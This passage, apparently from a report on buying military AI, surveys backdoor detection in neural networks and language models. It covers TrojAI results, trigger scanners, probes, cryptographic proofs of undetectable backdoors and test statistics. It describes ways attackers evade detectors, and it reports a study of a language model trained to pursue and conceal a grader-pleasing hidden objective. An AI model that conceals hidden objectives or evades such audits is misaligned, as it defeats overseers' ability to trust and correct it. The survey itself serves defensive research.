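A method called BAIT searches for the hidden response instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to produce a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. BAIT starts from each token in the vocabulary and follows the most probable continuations. Hasan and Hossain (2026) report in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* that BAIT separated clean from backdoored models almost perfectly when its developers tested it on 153 language models. They also note that an attacker can defeat it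 by training the model to use pieces of the hidden sentence in harmless answers.

### TrojAI's hidden tests

NIST, the US standards institute, tested detectors for TrojAI in a series of rounds. In each round, research teams received some models labelled clean or backdoored, built a detector, and submitted it as a sealed software package. NIST ran the package on models the teams had never seen, using machines with no network connection. Teams could submit about twice a day, which let them improve their scores by trial and error, so NIST kept other models in reserve to check for this. In some later rounds, the teams received only one clean and one backdoored example.

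NIST at first used a score that punished confident mistakes so heavily that teams learned to cap their detectors' confidence. It later switched its main measure to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models:

ROC-AUC = chance that a random backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one

Suppose a detector gives two backdoored models scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean models scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. There are six ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one, and the backdoored model scores higher in five of them, so the ROC-AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gets 1.

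Even a high ROC-AUC does not determine the suspicion score above which the ministry should reject a model. The ministry has one model and one score, and it must choose that threshold itself.

The weight-analysis team reported these results for seven consecutive rounds:

| Type of model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 |
| Object detection | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 |
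| Natural language processing | 0.95 |
| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 |

The reinforcement-learning scores are encouraging for a buyer of a small decision model. But most of TrojAI's agents moved around simple grids, and the team had other models of the same kind to learn from. The third malware round is another reason for caution, because the method that had scored 0.99 on two earlier malware tasks fell to 0.72 and made some of its mistakes with high confidence.

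Trigger inversion takes far more computing than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the contest, especially as the models grew. It also did better than weight analysis on models trained from scratch, where engineers have no shared original model whose weights they can subtract.

Neither approach carried over well from one kind of model to another. Teams had to do significant work to adapt an image detector to language, and many detectors overfitted, meaning they learned peculiarities of one round's models instead of general signs of a backdoor. The analysts found that detectors generally still worked on a new architecture or source dataset, but performed worse when the trigger changed or when training settings such as the learning rate did. The ministry is especially unlikely to know a foreign supplier's training settings.

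Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. That suggests the teams' methods missed different backdoors, so a ministry would be better off buying detection tools from more than one developer.

False alarms persisted throughout the programme. Natural trojans, which are accidental weaknesses in a model, may explain some of them, because trigger inversion can recover these as easily as planted backdoors. A false alarm could lead the ministry to reject a sound air-defence system and accuse an honest supplier.

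### Perfect scores and weaker backdoors

In a round on large language models, four teams' detectors achieved a perfect ROC-AUC of 1. That round included only backdoors that worked at least 95% of the time. Analysts later ran the four detectors on 12 of the models NIST had trained whose backdoors fell short of this standard. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing.

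The original triggers were unusually easy to find because they were fixed phrases that the models had memorized so thoroughly that they would complete them without being asked. For example, when a poisoned model saw only the first word of the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", it supplied the other two. A detector that relied on this memorization would presumably struggle with triggers that a model had memorized less thoroughly.

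Twelve models are too few to measure any one detector precisely, and the same experiment on an earlier round gave a different result. The models in that round answered questions about a passage of text, and the weaker backdoors mostly worked between 10% and 40% of the time. The analysts ran every detector that teams had submitted by March 2024, and the median loss of ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. Detectors can therefore find some weak backdoors, but one that scores perfectly on strong backdoors may miss weak ones. A weak backdoor can still be worth planting, as the earlier example of a missile salvo showed.

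### Probes that need the trigger

TrojAI's analysts got excellent results with linear probes, which are simple tests on a model's internal values. They fed a poisoned language model many texts, some with the trigger and some without, and recorded the values at each layer. They then calculated:

v = average values when the backdoor is active − average values when it is not

score = v · h

Here h is the set of values that a new text produces, and the dot product measures how far they point in the backdoor's direction. The analysts did this for every backdoor in 40 models. The median ROC-AUC at the best layer was 0.993, and most probes reached their full accuracy by about the fourth of 32 layers. A probe can therefore detect the backdoor from the model's internal state long before the harmful output appears.

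The probes' average score depended heavily on how the attacker trained the backdoor. It was 0.998 when the hidden response always came straight after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text.

To calculate v, the analysts needed examples in which the backdoor was active, which they had because they knew the triggers. A buyer with such examples would already have found the backdoor, so these figures do not show that a buyer could have found the backdoors with a probe. Probes would be useful after an incident. If the model missed a cruise missile coming from the north-east in combat, engineers could simulate more such raids, build a probe, and use it to flag later raids that put the model in the same state.

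The analysts also tried to find a backdoor's internal traces without labelled examples. They used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal values into thousands of features, some of which a person can interpret. When they compared one clean and one poisoned model, the trigger word "playfully" did not stand out from a harmless control word, "talkative".

Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed a better-informed defender, who already knows the hidden behaviour and wants to find the situation that triggers it, such as a particular year. Their tools, which also used sparse autoencoders, worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic models. An air-defence ministry is in a similar position, since it knows which behaviour it fears but not what would trigger it.

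### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published a backdoor scanner for language models in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner needs only the model's files and relies on three signals. It requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour, and no clean model for comparison.

Poisoned models tend to leak the data used to poison them. The researchers gave a model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and let it generate text from there, using 510 different settings for choosing the next word. Models that had learned a backdoor often reproduced whole training examples, including the trigger, and reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

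The trigger also changes how the model processes a prompt. Language models use a mechanism called attention to set how much each token influences the others. In a poisoned model, the trigger's tokens influenced one another strongly, but the rest of the prompt drew very little on them. The model's output became more predictable too. The measure of this is entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token. H is 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. A trigger that always produces the same sentence pushes H towards 0.

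The third signal is that an approximate version of a trigger often works. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a longer trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. A scanner can therefore expose a backdoor without recovering the exact phrase.

The scanner collects the leaked text and finds recurring strings, using a technique that biologists developed for spotting patterns in DNA. It then puts each string in front of ordinary prompts, measures the effects on attention and output, and ranks the strings as possible triggers. Because it tests only strings from the leaked text, it avoids searching through 10^22 combinations.

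Microsoft has tested the scanner only on language models, with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and reports few false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Backdoors with varied output, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. Microsoft advises using the scanner as one defence among several.

The scanner also depends on leaked text that contains the trigger, and a trigger that is a subject or a tone may leave no specific phrase to find. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained several models with hidden behaviours, including one that quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote enthusiastically about Harry Potter. They tried Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned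 data.

The scanner would not work on a small air-defence network, which has no attention between words and produces no text in which its training data could appear. If the supplier built its product on a language model, the ministry could run the scanner, but a trigger such as a low approach from the north-east would resemble the Harry Potter case more than a fixed phrase.

### A trigger already on the list

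A buyer who knows which behaviour to fear can search for it directly. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works for a defender who has the weights but no training data and no clean reference model. They built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Some backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests or label them safe. Others made it hostile in general or towards a named person.

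The researchers first tried gradient search, which uses the model's internal calculations to improve a string of tokens step by step until the model produces the feared behaviour. The search never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, it found jailbreaks, which are strings that overcome a model's safety training whether or not the model has a backdoor.

A much cruder method did better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the feared behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

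But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in prompts during training. The experiment therefore shows that a defender can recognise a trigger after trying it in the right place, which is much easier than finding one. A real defender could find a single-token trigger by trying the entire vocabulary, but testing pairs of tokens from even this list of 24,000 would mean 576 million combinations and about 86 billion prompts.

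Recognition failed in some models too. One safety classifier changed its answer for 97% of the random tokens, so ranking first did not set the trigger apart. In another model, hundreds of ordinary tokens worked better than the trigger, which ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues could often separate triggers from jailbreaks by also measuring how each candidate changed the link between the model's weights and its refusals. They also point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious, so a buyer might reject it without finding a trigger.

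Another warning sign the researchers propose, a shift in the model's score on a test of truthfulness, is less useful to a buyer. Some backdoors shifted the score by up to 10 points compared with a clean model that had the same fine-tuning. A buyer without that clean model would see only the final score and could not tell that it had shifted.

The list method suits air defence better than language, because the ministry can list the conditions an enemy could bring about. Suppose it divides the compass into 36 directions and altitude into five bands, and considers 12 types of missile. That makes 2,160 kinds of approach. Running 100 varied raids for each would take 216,000 simulations, which is quite practical. These would include the low approach from the north-east.

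Fuzzy triggers would help here, since a backdoor meant for one bearing might also respond to nearby bearings. Hughes and colleagues saw something similar when a model they trained to respond to phrases for Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time in some tests.

Listing every possible formation is much harder. Five identical drones, each in one of a thousand positions around the missile, can be arranged in about 8 trillion ways. Testing each arrangement in 100 raids would take about 26 years at a million raids a second. The ministry would have to choose which formations to try, and its best guide may be intelligence on how the neighbour's air force trains.

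### Comparing the model with another one

A second model can point to suspicious inputs that nobody thought to list. Haselhorst and colleagues take a public language model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it until its internal values match the suspect's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy picks up the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one, because none of those prompts activates it. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and look for the largest disagreements:

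score = sum over all layers of the distance between the two models' internal values

A version of this score that compares only the direction of the values put prompts that triggered the Harry Potter backdoor 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Prompts that came close without triggering it were only about four above. The gap was much smaller for a different backdoor that responded to a fixed string, with triggering prompts 15 standard deviations above ordinary ones and near misses 6 above.

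The test prompts covered 518 subjects, and the researchers had asked for a few of them to be close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain such subjects anyway. That is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter but less so for an obscure one that an intelligence service chose carefully.

The ministry could adapt the idea to a small decision network by training its own network to imitate the recommendations of the supplier's network in ordinary raids. It would then generate millions of unusual raids and examine those in which the two networks disagree. TrojAI teams had some success with a related method, training several "student" models to copy a suspect model and testing for discrepancies. The two networks will also disagree about unusual raids for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, so analysts would have to investigate the disagreements before concluding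 that one exists.

A buyer that knows which public model its supplier started from can compare it with the finished model. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several ways to do this on backdoored versions of one Qwen model with 4 billion weights. Their best method takes the difference between the two sets of weights, extracts the main directions of change, and translates each into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word describing the hidden behaviour was among the first ten.

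Unlike the researchers, an auditor wouldn't know which word to look for and would have to spot it in the list. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. A version of their method that looks for triggers ranked the trigger just as high in the control models, so a high rank may show only that the word appeared often in the training data. An auditor would still have to check whether the word changes the model's behaviour.

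An attacker who expects the comparison can avoid it. Petrowitsch and colleagues hid backdoors from methods that compare outputs or internal values by penalising any change in the model's behaviour on clean prompts during training. They hid backdoors from methods that compare weights by reordering the model's hidden units. No single method withstood both tricks, but an auditor can run more than one. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors can evade every practical search.

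### What auditors find with different access

A buyer that can only query a model has even fewer options. Hasan and Hossain tested one, feeding a model's output back to it as the next input, up to ten times, so that the text drifted towards the data used in fine-tuning. Starting from 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for a joke, they exposed backdoors in five of six language models. Repeating the same prompt instead worked for only one of 120 combinations of prompt and model. However, these backdoors were easy to recognise because they produced obviously malicious text, whereas a missile in the wrong place on a list is much harder to notice.

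In 2025 Marks and colleagues, a group led by researchers at Anthropic, tested how much an auditor's access to a model matters. They trained a language model to favour behaviour it had learned automated graders reward, even where users would not want it, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to discover the hidden objective without being told what it was. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only query the model and failed.

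The ministry has the model's weights but not its training data. No team in the exercise was in that position, so the exercise cannot show how much each kind of access contributed. The hidden objective also affected the model's behaviour in many situations, but a backdoor that responds only to one kind of raid would give auditors far fewer chances to notice it.

Marks and several colleagues followed this in 2026 with AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours for testing auditing methods. Hughes and colleagues cite it as finding that, with the right questions, an auditor can get some compromised models to disclose that they were modified. This can work only on models that answer in words, so it would not help with a network that returns only a ranked list.

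## Whether a backdoor can be made undetectable

A search of a model's weights might miss a backdoor that a better search would find. For some models, however, cryptographers have proved that no practical search could find one. A malicious supplier can give such a model a hidden behaviour that only the holder of a secret key can activate, and can make the model look honestly trained to any tester with realistic computing power. To detect the backdoor, the tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe nobody can solve in a reasonable time. The proofs cover particular kinds of model and tester, so the ministry needs to know whether they cover its own case.

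### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, define the term through a guessing game. A tester receives a model that came from either an honest training procedure or a malicious one, and has to say which:

advantage = |share of backdoored models flagged − share of clean models flagged|

A tester that flags 30% of the backdoored models and 30% of the clean ones has an advantage of 0, meaning it does no better than guessing. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible key.

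This definition describes what happens as models and keys grow, so it gives no figure for a particular network with 64 units per layer. It also compares the malicious procedure with a specific honest one. The ministry can ignore a proof about an elaborate procedure that it would never accept.

### Hiding from a tester who can only send queries

As with signed model files, anyone with the public key can check a digital signature on a message, but only the holder of the secret key can feasibly produce one.

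Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can backdoor any model by adding a signature check. The altered model reads part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the supplier chose. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the model handles them as before. A tester who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to see any misbehaviour, so running more simulated raids would not help. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography needs at least that assumption.

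Even with the weights, a tester cannot feasibly find an input that activates the backdoor. The weights do contain the signature check, however, and Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt to hide it. In a network as small as the one Palmas trained, so much extra machinery would probably stand out, and the ministry could then reject the model without seeing the backdoor work.

This kind of backdoor would also make an attack hard to investigate. Seeing signed inputs, however many, doesn't help an observer make a new one, a property the researchers call non-replicability. The model would fail again if the ministry replayed the recorded raid exactly, but not if its engineers changed the part that served as the message, because the signature would no longer match. The engineers might well conclude that the original failure had been a glitch.

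An enemy would struggle to deliver such a trigger through its aircraft's movements, because a signature usually takes several hundred bits and the enemy would have to encode them in noisy radar tracks. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make the trigger survive some disturbance. Even so, an attacker could much more easily put a signature in the input of a language model that processes messages or reports than in that of a network that receives only positions and speeds.

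### Hiding from a tester with the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that some backdoors are undetectable to a tester who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. This result covers far fewer models, all with a single hidden layer whose incoming weights are set at random and stay fixed while the output layer is trained. The malicious supplier draws those weights from a subtly different distribution that conceals a secret pattern. Adding the pattern to an input reverses the model's answer.

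For one type of network, telling a backdoored network from a clean one would require solving a lattice problem, such as finding short routes between points in a grid with very many dimensions. For another type, the proof relies on the assumption that nobody can efficiently find a "planted clique", a group of points hidden in a large random network that are all connected to each other.

The supplier in this proof runs the declared program on the declared data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof of training that covers the data and the program would therefore pass. Disclosing the random numbers afterwards wouldn't reveal the tampering, because they look genuine. The buyer has to control where they come from, for example by supplying them or by generating them jointly with the supplier. The method of Choi and colleagues described earlier, which computes the random seed from hashes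 of the training records, would also remove most of the supplier's freedom to choose the random numbers.

Training adjusts all the layers of most networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the starting numbers could survive that. The secret key may also give an attacker less of an advantage than it seems to. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that in the lattice version, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively than those made with the key.

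*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) shows that a supplier can backdoor a network of any depth so that a tester with the weights cannot detect it, provided the supplier obfuscates the network before delivery. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand how it works. The proof assumes one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation, under which nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that are the same size and behave identically. For classifiers, the backdoor is also non-replicable.

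Extending the constructions to language models also requires assuming that a secret code can be hidden in an ordinary-looking prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues give the example of a pattern of deliberate typing errors. They call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues consider the kind of obfuscation they rely on far too inefficient for practical use.

This proof compares the backdoored model with an honest model that the supplier has also obfuscated, so it does not apply to a ministry that refuses obfuscated models. A supplier could reasonably argue that obfuscation protects trade secrets or personal data from training that the weights may reveal, and the ministry would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

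Draguns and colleagues (2024) worked on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, describes their method as writing cryptographic functions directly into the weights, and lists the property they claim as "unelicitability", meaning that a defender who has the weights still cannot trigger the backdoor. This is weaker than undetectability, because the defender might still notice something odd in the weights.

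### A tester with unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues proved in 2026 that even a tester with unlimited computing power could not detect some backdoors. Their result covers deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer consists of fixed random numbers and has far fewer outputs than inputs. The later layers can learn freely, but they must not stretch or squeeze differences too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness values in a digital photograph.

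The backdoor is a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each input number. When the supplier adds the pattern to any input, the input changes a great deal but the model's output hardly changes. An ordinary trigger does the reverse, producing a large change in the output from a small change in the input. An attacker might use the pattern to make a threat look like something harmless, but would need fine control over every number the model receives.

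If the first layer turns n inputs into m outputs, then, ignoring constants and logarithms:

greatest possible advantage ≈ √(m/n)

With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, the formula gives about 0.1, so a perfect tester would flag backdoored models at most about 10 percentage points more often than clean ones. In the researchers' demonstration, on small pictures of clothing, the layer turned 784 inputs into 256 outputs, for which the formula gives about 0.57. A value that high guarantees little protection against detection, and the researchers leave the exact figure for future work.

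However, the supplier's secret gives a large advantage. In a test on a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the planted pattern changed the output by only 1.6 × 10^−10, while the best pattern found by three other search methods changed it by 0.03. Bogdanov and colleagues concede that their guarantee against an all-powerful tester no longer holds at such extreme settings, though they think practical tests would still fail.

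Honest networks of this type also contain such patterns, but nobody can efficiently find them, whereas the malicious supplier has kept one. If a mathematical breakthrough let the ministry find a pattern in its model, it would have found a real weakness but still couldn't tell whether anyone had planted it. As with the supplier who deleted training tracks, evidence of intent would have to come from outside the weights.

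| Backdoor | Tester it defeats | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (2022) | Queries only | Any | One-way functions |
| Rigged random numbers (2022) | Weights and training data | One hidden layer with fixed random inputs | Lattice or planted-clique problems are hard |
| Obfuscated network (2024) | Weights | Any network that the supplier obfuscates | One-way functions and strong obfuscation |
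| Rigged first layer (2026) | Weights and unlimited computing power | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | Nothing for the disguise; hard lattice problems to stop others from using the backdoor |

None of the three results for testers who have the weights covers a network like Palmas's, in which training adjusts every layer and nobody obfuscates the result. But a malicious supplier could choose an architecture that they do cover. Bogdanov and colleagues also cite two other 2026 papers that bring similar methods closer to the image classifiers people use, though the guarantees are weaker or partly experimental.

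### When a defender can win

A tester may be unable to clear a model in advance, so *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) considers a defender who checks each input as it arrives. In the paper's game, an attacker chooses a clean function that gives yes-or-no answers, and a trigger is then picked at random. The attacker next makes a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from the clean one on at most a small share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

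A defender with unlimited computing power can use the suspect function against itself. It collects a batch of the function's answers, small enough that it probably contains no corrupted ones, and uses the batch to predict the answer for the input in question. It repeats this with many fresh batches and takes a vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function's own answer, the defender raises the alarm. With enough votes, the chance of a wrong verdict comes to at most about:

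chance of error ≈ 15 × d × ε

Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible combination of answers. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the chance of error is about 1.5%. A neural network is far more flexible. If d were 45,000, roughly the number of weights in Palmas's network, the chance of error would stay that low only for backdoors that affect no more than about one input in 45 million. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch this way because the defender can learn from larger batches before encountering a corrupted answer.

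The general method takes impractically long. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast version exists for any family of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. For some families, defence is even easier than learning. A decision tree, for instance, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the defender only has to count how many an input takes. In a tree with 1,000 end points, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching one that takes 20 questions or more. An input that takes that many is suspicious, because a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs many questions to single them out. The proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely, but some kinds of air raid are more likely than others.

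No fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing on the much larger family of all reasonably sized logic circuits, if one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist. Christiano and colleagues add that the defender would win easily if it had the secret from which the attacker built the function. This is a theoretical argument for demanding records of how a supplier made its model.

The favourable results also depend on the trigger being chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues note that if the attacker could choose it, inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy. A hostile neighbour would choose a trigger that suited its own missiles, so the ministry can't rely on these guarantees.

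### Why poisoned data cannot hide a secret key

In all the undetectable backdoors above, the attacker controls more than the training data. Kaneko proved in October 2026 that an attacker who can only poison the data cannot get the same protection from detection. The theorem applies when the model learns the hidden rule that decides which inputs are triggers only from the labels on poisoned examples, such as missile tracks labelled as birds.

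The proof is short. Suppose an attacker labels some examples according to the secret rule, and ordinary training on them produces a working backdoor. The training program has then learned the rule from those examples. A defender with an equally large set of examples, correctly marked as triggers or non-triggers, can run the same program and learn it too. The attacker's success rate carries over:

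defender's error = (missed triggers × share of triggers) + (false alarms × share of non-triggers)

If half the inputs are triggers, and the attacker's method produces a model that misses 5% of them and reacts wrongly to 1% of the others, the defender can expect a copy of the rule that is wrong about 3% of the time. By the same argument, the attacker cannot use poisoning to install a rule that no efficient program can learn from examples.

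A secret key does not change this. If the key is part of the input, the defender can read it. If it is in the weights, training must have put it there using the labels, so the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, made by Alibaba, Meta, Mistral and Google. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was 512 or higher. Under the hard rule, the model had to multiply each number by a secret weight, add up the results, divide by 1,024 and check whether the remainder was 512 or more. The defender trained a copy of the same base model to answer yes or no, using as many labelled examples as the attacker.

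With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models applied the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models identified triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. For the hard rule, accuracy on both sides stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing. The attackers' models still classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule.

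In another experiment, a text triggered the backdoor if it contained every one of up to ten chosen strings. Kaneko tried six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 and recorded the smallest at which the attacker's error fell to 5%, then did the same for the defender. The two sides' typical sizes were either the same or one step apart, and the attacker never needed more than the defender.

The results were also close for three published attacks. The attackers' accuracy was 86% and the defenders' 84% when the trigger was hidden in sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was hidden in writing style, and 90% and 88% when it was hidden in word statistics.

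### What Kaneko's theorem leaves out

The theorem is about reconstructing a rule, not detecting whether one exists. Like the probes in the previous section, it requires examples of the trigger, and finding those examples is the hardest part of the ministry's problem.

Kaneko tested a defender who had to find examples without knowing the rule. A trigger-inversion tool proposed likely triggers, and the backdoored model's responses supplied the labels. This worked as well as perfect labels for triggers made of one or two strings. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly one step more data, and with ten, the method usually failed even with 10,000 examples.

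The theorem would also help most after an incident. The ministry can simulate variations on the failed raid, label each by whether the model drops the missile again, and train a second model to predict the failures. If the cause is poisoned labels, cryptography won't prevent the second model from learning that the failure depends on a low approach from the north-east. If the cause is a signature check, the first model will behave normally on every variation that breaks the signature.

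The theorem also does not cover a supplier who writes the weights directly or rigs the random numbers used in training. Nor does it cover an attacker who designs the poisoned inputs themselves around a secret key, or one who deletes selected records, because deletion changes which examples the model sees and not their labels. The theorem assumes that training examples are drawn independently from a fixed source. In reinforcement learning, the model's own choices affect what it sees next, so the theorem as stated does not cover a secretly reversed reward.

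### What follows for each supplier

The undetectability results matter most if the supplier is malicious, because it controls the architecture, the random numbers and the final weights. If the supplier uses a method that the proofs cover, the ministry cannot rely on the scanners described in the previous section to find the backdoor, however much it spends on them. The ministry can make those methods harder to use by requiring the supplier to hand over the weights, refusing obfuscated models and fixed random layers, and supplying the random numbers itself. The proofs described here would then no longer apply to a small decision network, but a search could still miss a backdoor.

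If the supplier is honest and an outsider has poisoned its labels, Kaneko's theorem rules out a cryptographic barrier to reconstruction. The supplier is also well placed to investigate because it has the data and the training program, but it has no reason to suspect particular records. The theorem is less reassuring if the outsider has gained deeper access to the company. A rogue engineer could plant a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe by tampering with the random-number generator, even if the employer is honest and the data and code are unaltered.

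If the supplier is honest and its model is merely flawed, nobody has hidden anything and there is no key. An accidental weakness may still be very hard to find, as the patterns in honestly trained networks with random first layers show. But the enemy doesn't know the weakness in advance either, so it faces the same search as the ministry.

### The absence of known cases

If a backdoor is undetectable, inspectors will find nothing whether or not it is there. So although nobody has reported finding a cryptographically hidden backdoor in a deployed system, that does not show how common such backdoors are.

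The reply is correct about inspections of the weights, but it is not evidence that such backdoors exist, because it applies equally to every model of the relevant kind, including those from the ministry's closest allies. The proofs also cover only attempts to find the backdoor in the model itself. Someone still has to write the code that plants the backdoor, store the key and pass it to the forces that will use it. A defector, a leaked archive or a stolen key could expose the operation without any search of the weights. The lack of reports from those sources is some evidence that these backdoors are rare, though intelligence services keep secrets for decades.

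An attacker may also have little reason to build a cryptographic backdoor. Ordinary backdoors can escape the available scanners if they work less reliably or respond to a situation instead of a fixed phrase. They are also easier to build, and a pilot can activate one by flying a certain route. For an air-defence model that takes in only radar data, an ordinary backdoor is the more likely danger. A cryptographic one becomes more plausible if the ministry moves to a large language model that reads text from outside, because an enemy could then put the signature that triggers the backdoor in that text.

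## What a clean test result is worth

Most searches for a backdoor find nothing, either because the model is sound or because the testers never tried the backdoor's trigger. Basic probability theory helps the ministry decide how much a clean result should reassure it.

### Three thousand raids without a failure

Suppose the ministry simulates 3,000 raids, drawn at random from one range of scenarios, and the model ranks the threats acceptably in all of them. If the model fails in a share p of such raids, its chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians set that chance at 5% and solve for p, which gives the "rule of three":

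(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 raids without a failure, the ministry can say with 95% confidence that the model's failure rate is at most 0.1%. This means that a model with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 3,000 without a failure. A single failure would raise the upper bound to about 4.7 ÷ 3,000, or 0.16%.

The raids have to be independent of one another. A simple network gives the same answer to the same raid every time, so running one raid 3,000 times counts as one trial. Slight variations on 30 recorded raids may count as little more than 30 trials, for which the bound is about 10%. The raids should also be new to the model, which might otherwise have memorised the right answers. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper on how the US armed services buy AI, quotes a Pentagon testing manual that requires the government's test data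 to be independent of the contractor's training data.

Even then, the bound applies only to the kind of input tested. A language model's backdoor might be triggered by two particular words, in order, from a vocabulary of 50,000. A random pair of words would match that trigger about once in 2.5 billion tries. A tester who puts one random pair into each of 3,000 prompts has about one chance in 830,000 of hitting it, and would need about 7.5 billion prompts for a 95% chance. The 0.1% bound would be true of this model on random pairs, but useless against an attacker, who knows which two words to type.

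The same goes for air defence. If a low approach from the north-east makes up one in 10,000 simulated raids, a test of 3,000 raids has only a 26% chance of including at least one, but the neighbour can send every missile that way.

Testing by category is the better plan. If the ministry runs 100 raids for each of the 2,160 kinds of approach on its list and nothing fails, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate for any one kind, taken alone, is below 3%. With so many kinds, a few could pass by luck, so the bound rises to about 10% if the ministry wants 95% confidence about all of them at once. That is much looser than 0.1%, but more useful, because it holds for whichever listed approach the neighbour picks. A trigger that worked only 20% of the time on one of those approaches would almost certainly show up within 100 raids. The plan does not test drone formations that are missing from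 the list.

### What a clean scan does to the odds

The rule of three puts an upper bound on a model's failure rate, but it doesn't give the probability that someone planted a backdoor. The ministry needs Bayes' rule for that. It starts with the probability of a backdoor estimated before the test (the prior) and adjusts it by how likely the test result would be with and without a backdoor.

Take some invented figures. The ministry puts the prior at 5%. Its scanner catches 80% of backdoored models and falsely flags 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 such purchases, the ministry could expect:

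| | Scanner flags the model | Scan is clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No backdoor | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Of the 865 models with a clean scan, 10 have a backdoor, so a clean scan lowers the probability from 5% to about 1.2%. Of the 135 flagged models, 40 have one, so a flag raises it to about 30%. Some of the 95 false alarms would probably come from natural trojans, in which case the supplier is honest but the model still needs fixing.

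The same calculation in terms of odds shows what the clean scan contributes:

odds after a clean scan = odds before × (share of backdoored models that pass ÷ share of other models that pass)

Here the fraction is 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or 0.22, so a clean scan cuts the odds of a backdoor to less than a quarter of what they were. Now suppose the supplier got hold of the scanner and adjusted the backdoor until the scanner caught only 10% of backdoored models. The fraction becomes 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, and the probability stays at 5% whether the scanner passes the model or flags it. For the undetectable backdoors described in the previous section, the fraction is close to 1 for every practical scanner.

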